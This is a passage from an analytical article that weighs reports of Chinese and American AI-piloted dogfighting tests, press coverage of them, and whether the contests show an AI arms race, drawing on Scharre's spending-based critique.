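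where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *n* is the number of g the aircraft pulls. A drone flying at 30 metres a second and pulling 4 g can reverse direction in about 2.5 seconds, in a circle with a radius of 24 metres. A fighter at 230 metres a second, pulling 9 g, needs about 8 seconds and a radius of 600 metres. (These speeds are illustrative and are not CARDC's.) If a human reacts half a second late, the drone turns 36 degrees in the meantime and the fighter only 11. A fight between small drones therefore exaggerates the value of quick reactions, which is where a machine has the clearest advantage over a person.

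A fighter pilot also has missiles, radar and usually a wingman to think about, none of which were part of the CARDC fight. The test is good evidence that a trained agent can run on a cheap onboard computer and out-manoeuvre a remotely controlled drone, but little evidence of how the same agent would do against Banger or Fang in a jet.

### Later research and the missing full-size test

The CARDC team's later air combat research went back to simulators. In *Autonomous decision-making in close-range game under imperfect information for unmanned aerial vehicles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), the drone has incomplete knowledge of its opponent, so a second model predicts where the opponent will go. The agent uses EfficientZero, an algorithm first developed to learn Atari games from little practice. But the simulation treats the drone as a point moving through space with three degrees of freedom,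 without the full rotation of a real aircraft. The TD3-Transformer agent, which uses the recent history of a fight as well as its current state, performed well with disturbed observations and against new opponents. Those results also came from numerical experiments, and the researchers presented them as useful for a future move to real aircraft.

*Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025) reports that most results with AI in aviation remain at the laboratory stage, without thorough testing in real flight. The review, from the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and Northwestern Polytechnical University, both in Xi'an, also finds that models transfer poorly between types of aircraft, which counts against using one AI pilot for the whole PLA fleet.

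They cite the American X-62A as an example of AI flying a full-size fighter through complex combat manoeuvres. They say it outperformed human pilots, although the US Air Force would not disclose who won the 2023 flights. Their main Chinese test aircraft is a J-10 with a swivelling engine nozzle and flight controls that, like the X-62A's, can imitate the handling of other fighters. They discuss it as a platform for testing sensors and flight controls. They report that under strong electronic interference, the J-10's radar readings jumped while its optical sensors stayed steady, and the software that combined the two produced a distorted picture, which a dogfighting agent would have to act on.

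The review also describes Shenying-1, a simulation system from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences for battles of 32 aircraft against 32. The plan is to solve problems such as choosing among several targets and evading missiles in simulation, then connect the system to test aircraft.

These papers and the press reports on them contain no account of an AI flying a full-size Chinese fighter against a human pilot. The PLA could have flown such a test in secret, since DARPA did not disclose its own for seven months.

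### Virtual fighters, parade drones and models

Chinese state television has called the simulated fighters that join real ones in exercises "virtual forces". In Liang (2026), *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training*, the military commentator Zhang Junshe suggested that in the future, data from these exercises could help AI pilots move from following rules to learning from examples, and AI-controlled virtual aircraft could join the training. Recordings from real jets would also let developers find errors in their simulators.

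China is also building aircraft for crewed-uncrewed teaming, in which piloted fighters and drones fight together. Liang noted that the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 included "wingman" drones, meant to accompany piloted aircraft, and air superiority drones, meant to fight other aircraft. Global Times credits the drones in the parade with "autonomous collaboration", which is hard to verify from a parade because aircraft on display make no decisions.

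The newest design, a light fighter from the state-owned manufacturer AVIC, has been shown publicly only as models. AVIC displayed two versions, one with a cockpit and one without, at the Zhuhai airshow on 4 December 2026. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) gives the fighter's maximum speed as Mach 1.5 and its ceiling as about 15,000 metres. It would carry about 600 kilograms of weapons inside its stealthy body, or far more under its wings when stealth mattered less.

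Fu Qianshao, a Chinese military commentator, told Fan and Liang that China had already worked on converting its retired J-5, J-6 and J-7 fighters into target drones or other uncrewed aircraft. He said the new idea was to design piloted and uncrewed versions of a fighter together and build them on the same production line. Leaving out the cockpit and life-support equipment would make room for more fuel, so the uncrewed version might fly farther. In Fu's typical mission, one piloted fighter would command several uncrewed copies. The pilot would know what they could do because the two versions would perform alike apart from range, but each copy would still need software that could fly it through a fight.

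## Were these answers to DARPA, and is there a race?

The researchers behind the 2023 drone fight had read about DARPA's programme in some detail and measured China's progress against America's. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state published their result, or the story of Fang's defeat, as a reply to DARPA. Most of the comparisons with DARPA came from newspapers and foreign analysts.

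### Who made the comparison

In 2021, the comparisons between Fang's defeat and Banger's came from outside China, in Business Insider, The War Zone and the Georgetown newsletter that Schneier reprinted. The passages that foreign outlets quoted from PLA Daily and Global Times do not mention DARPA or the United States. The closest is PLA Daily's remark that using training simulations had become "a common goal for major military powers around the world". That remark is about simulators, which air forces have used for decades, not about machines beating pilots. The full articles may have gone further, but foreign reporters are unlikely to have left out a boast about outdoing DARPA.

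CARDC's researchers did compare themselves with the Americans. According to Chen in 2022, they claimed that their system trained drones thousands of times faster than comparable American technology. A year later the South China Morning Post reported their view that research on AI pilots had begun in the United States about 60 years earlier and that China had caught up quickly. But the newspaper, not the researchers, presented the drone fight alongside Heron's win and the X-62A's flights.

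The same Hong Kong newspaper's earlier coverage of the American contest was more skeptical. Chan's *In the dogfights of the future, are these the new top guns?* reported in August 2020 that military analysts doubted whether Falco's 5–0 win showed that AI was the better pilot.

### Studied, copied or answered

Calling the Chinese work an answer to DARPA could mean that researchers studied the American programme, that they copied its contest format, or that the state published the results as a reply.

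There is strong evidence that Chinese researchers studied DARPA's work. Of the 32 references in the drone paper by Zhang and colleagues, five concern that work. One is DARPA's notice of the AlphaDogfight final, which the researchers recorded accessing on 10 March 2021, three months before PLA Daily wrote about Fang. Another is a 2021 conference paper by Pope's team at Lockheed Martin. The other three are Chinese articles about Air Combat Evolution, the earliest published in a missile journal in the first half of 2020, before Falco's first public fight.

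Copying is harder to show. Good evidence would be a shared detail with no other likely source, such as AlphaDogfight's 2-degree gun cone, but the public accounts contain none. The contests share only a general format, in which an AI and a person fight one-on-one at close range. Engineers had worked on this kind of combat for decades. The CARDC paper cites a 1965 book on the mathematics of pursuit and a 1975 NASA report on a program for one-on-one air combat. It also cites Chinese papers that applied reinforcement learning to air combat in 2017 and 2018, before ACE began.

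A more specific resemblance is that CARDC carried out a version of the small-drone stage that DARPA had planned and then skipped. The War Zone had reported in 2021 that DARPA hoped to fly its drones that year, and CARDC's researchers could have found the plan in the Chinese articles on ACE. But small drones are also the obvious starting point for any team that expects some crashes.

The drone test can't have been a response to the X-62A's first AI flights, because CARDC submitted its paper in October 2022 and those flights took place that December. Newspapers reported the two results within weeks of each other. The test could still have been a response to AlphaDogfight, but a paper in a Chinese-language aeronautics journal, written mainly for other engineers, would be an odd way for a government to make a public reply.

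PLA Daily had domestic reasons to run the Fang story. Business Insider noted that Xi Jinping had repeatedly called for realistic training, including simulations, to make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience. The story showed a brigade doing this with an AI opponent it had built itself.

The newspaper still publishes such stories. In August 2026, *空中对抗，飞来“数字战机”* ("Digital fighters join the air battle"), by Li Jianqing and Chen Liqiang, described four real fighters taking on four virtual ones. The unit's leaders spoke of saving money, reducing wear on aircraft and lowering risk, much as PLA Daily had in 2021. The article does not mention the United States. Liang gave similar reasons in Global Times that month. The 2021 story fits this pattern well enough to be explained without an American rival.

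Global Times may have had a different motive, since its English edition is written for foreigners and its version of the Fang story was the one that spread abroad. It could have wanted to impress foreign readers without having DARPA in mind.

### How each side used the results

Americans were already giving strong warnings about Chinese AI before news of Fang's defeat reached other countries. Early in 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and called China "an AI peer in many areas". The War Zone quoted both statements in its article on the simulator fights, but the commission had reached its conclusion months earlier, so Fang's defeat played no part in it.

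Three years later Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall used an American success to make a similar case. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reported for the Associated Press that the X-62A's operators believed no other country had an AI jet like theirs. After his flight, Kendall said, "We have to keep running. And we have to run fast." The Star's headline, *US aims to stay ahead of China in using AI*, had the same theme.

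The commission feared that America was unprepared, while Kendall had just flown in what its operators considered the world's leading AI jet, yet both wanted America to move faster. These positions are consistent, because a country can want to catch up in one area and keep its lead in another. But if the advice is the same whoever is winning, contest results can't do much to support it. Copp also gave reasons that have little to do with any contest. The F-35 fighter programme, with an estimated cost of $1.7 trillion, had run late and over budget, and the Air Force wanted smaller, cheaper aircraft. It planned a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft, with the first operating by 2028.

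Chinese military writers also point to the advantage of moving first. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of China's Central Military Commission, described "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into its forces, as a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. In October 2026 PLA Daily printed a report by Zhang Kejin, Li Bingfeng and Mao Zhipeng, *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* ("Using AI well to strengthen combat power"), about a Rocket Force brigade practising against a virtual drone. A short commentary beside it recalled how firearms replaced blades and machines replaced mules, and argued that whoever masters a new technology first holds the initiative, but did not name a rival.

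Specialists in air combat were more guarded. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked for China's state aircraft manufacturer, wrote in *A survey of air combat artificial intelligence* that AI "might potentially dominate the next generation of air operation". But they listed uncertainty, safety, interpretability and transferring an agent from one setting to another as unsolved problems. CARDC cited their survey in its drone paper. Yang Wei, chief designer of the J-20 stealth fighter, suggested a more modest role in 2020, saying that AI could help the pilots of next-generation fighters make decisions.

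### Had China left the simulator?

Copp also wrote for the Associated Press in May 2024 that there was "no indication" that China had found a way to run tests outside a simulator. The South China Morning Post had reported CARDC's drone fight 14 months earlier, so the claim, taken literally, was wrong unless one rejects CARDC's account altogether.

The sentence makes more sense in context. Copp had just described how the X-62A's software trains in a simulator, is tested in flight, and then trains further in the simulator on the flight data. No public Chinese account describes a full-size fighter doing that, and CARDC's agent had flown only on a small drone. It would have been fair to say that China had shown no AI-flown fighter comparable to the X-62A.

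The South China Morning Post's *US air force’s AI-powered F-16 jet comes up trumps in dogfight* carried the Associated Press story under a subheading with the slightly different wording that there was no indication China could "train AI agents outside a simulator to fly in war". This is easier to defend, because CARDC had trained its agent in simulation and only tested it outside. But the subheading didn't mention that the newspaper had earlier reported a Chinese AI victory in the open air.

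In a 2024 article on explainable AI, Chen described "growing intensity in the AI arms race between Washington and Beijing". Chen wrote that the United States had begun testing AI in air combat earlier than China, and that American pilots had taken their dogfighting AI into the sky while China was still flying drones against each other. Chen and Copp therefore disagree about whether China had tested an AI outside a simulator, and Chen was right that it had. They agree that the United States was ahead with full-size aircraft, but even a large lead would not rule out a race.

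### How far to trust the Chinese claims

Military purchasing is one reason to take the claims seriously. The PLA advertises many of its contracts, and these notices are a better guide to its intentions than a newspaper feature because a supplier has to deliver what the PLA orders. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* summarised a 2025 study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won more than one. Cole McFaul, a CSET researcher quoted in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, said of such data that "the sheer ambition of what they're trying to do is surprising".

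In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) reviewed thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. They looked at command, communications, surveillance and targeting, which matter more to most military operations than dogfighting. The requests are good evidence of a broad and serious programme, but they don't help much in judging how good Fang's opponent was. The most sensitive projects are also unlikely to appear in public notices.

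Chanakya Forum's *The PLA seeks greater intelligence* (2021) said that Chinese media "does tend to hype up" the country's technological progress, but accepted that the PLA was investing heavily. Foreign accounts of the Global Times story also differed. Chanakya Forum reported that the AI had shot down Fang more than once, while the newsletter in Schneier said it had shot down several pilots. Repeated losses by one pilot are much weaker evidence of the AI's ability than losses by several, because he may have had a weakness that the AI could exploit.

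Chinese specialists writing for each other are less positive about China's military AI than the headlines are. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of the 59 came from people affiliated with the PLA and 16 from the defence industry. Many of the writers thought China was behind the United States. They worried about collecting and managing military data, building high-end sensors, keeping communications working in a major war, and testing systems well enough to trust them.

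Sensors and communications directly affect air combat. An agent would no longer have perfect information, and a pilot commanding several drones would need a radio link that survives jamming.

Such admissions carry some weight because criticising the PLA can damage a Chinese researcher's career. For that reason, Bresnick even treated recommendations for future work as hints of present weakness. But he chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they aren't evidence of what most Chinese experts believe. Researchers everywhere also have an interest in describing problems that need funding. The articles stop at the end of 2022, before the drone paper appeared. Stokes (2024) testified to a US congressional commission that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". That secrecy could hide either a strong programme or a weak one.

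The 2021 and 2023 reports probably describe real systems, but the quality of those systems is unknown. A PLA brigade had little reason to claim a training tool that didn't exist, and CARDC published its work under its researchers' names. The step from "an AI won" to "China's AI beats pilots" is doubtful, and both state media and foreign newspapers had reasons to encourage it.

### The arms-race argument

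The argument that these contests reveal an arms race has three premises:

1. China and the United States are both developing AI that can beat fighter pilots.
2. Each is doing it largely because of the other.
3. The rivalry is driving their military efforts up at an abnormal rate.

The contests are good evidence that both countries are developing such AI, but weaker evidence of their motives. CARDC's reading shows that Chinese researchers follow American work, though following a competitor's research is normal in any technical field. The War Zone attributed the surge of American interest in military AI "in no small part" to China, but both air forces also want cheaper training or cheaper aircraft, and would want them even without a rival.

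The weakest premise is that military spending is growing abnormally fast. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, tested it against the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two countries of roughly comparable strength increase military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and sometimes reaches 20 or 25. Scharre thought the United States and China might well meet the other conditions, but not the one on spending growth. In 2020, the United States spent about $5 billion on defence AI research and development, or 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion.

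A small share can grow very fast without moving the total. If the rest of the budget stayed flat, the growth *g* in AI spending needed to raise the whole by 10 per cent would be

$$g = \frac{0.10}{0.007} \approx 14$$

or 1,400 per cent, which means multiplying AI spending by 15 in a single year. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent, which would still require an elevenfold increase. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that is better at putting the technology to use.

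Research budgets leave out the aircraft that AI makes possible, but the premise is still wrong when those aircraft are counted. At an illustrative $30 million each, the 1,000 uncrewed aircraft the US Air Force was planning would cost $30 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $3 billion a year, less than half a per cent of a $700 billion annual budget.

A better objection is that Wallace's test is too broad. Two countries could race to build combat drones while their total spending hardly changed, by taking the money from tanks or crewed jets. Checking for this would require several years of figures on drone spending in both countries. Scharre's figures cover only the United States, and CSET's contract notices give a count of awards but no growth rate. It is therefore unclear whether there is a narrower race in combat drones, and a handful of dogfights isn't enough evidence to decide.

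Scharre also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. This is a good objection to most talk of an AI arms race, but it is weaker here because an agent trained to get behind another aircraft and shoot it down is very close to a weapon.

He does think the competition is dangerous. He prefers to call it a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe, and the other responds. His main example is speed. If one side's machines decide faster than people can, the other side may feel forced to hand over more decisions as well, until neither has much control over how a war escalates. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" at which combat becomes too fast for human decision-making, and American writers call something similar "hyperwar".

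The dogfights fit this worry better than they fit the idea of a spending race. CARDC's team wrote that autonomous aircraft "can completely outperform humans in terms of reaction speed", and DARPA wants AI to take over "split-second maneuvering". A pilot who believes the opponent has such a system has a strong reason to want one too, as the X-62A's test pilots told Copp.

Scharre also worries that believing in a race, even mistakenly, could lead militaries to cut testing short. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The published record of AI dogfighting shows no such haste so far. The Americans built up to their dogfights cautiously, and CARDC used small drones.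 The pressure will be greater once an air force has to decide whether an agent is ready for armed aircraft. Bresnick found that Chinese experts were worried about weak testing standards, among other problems.
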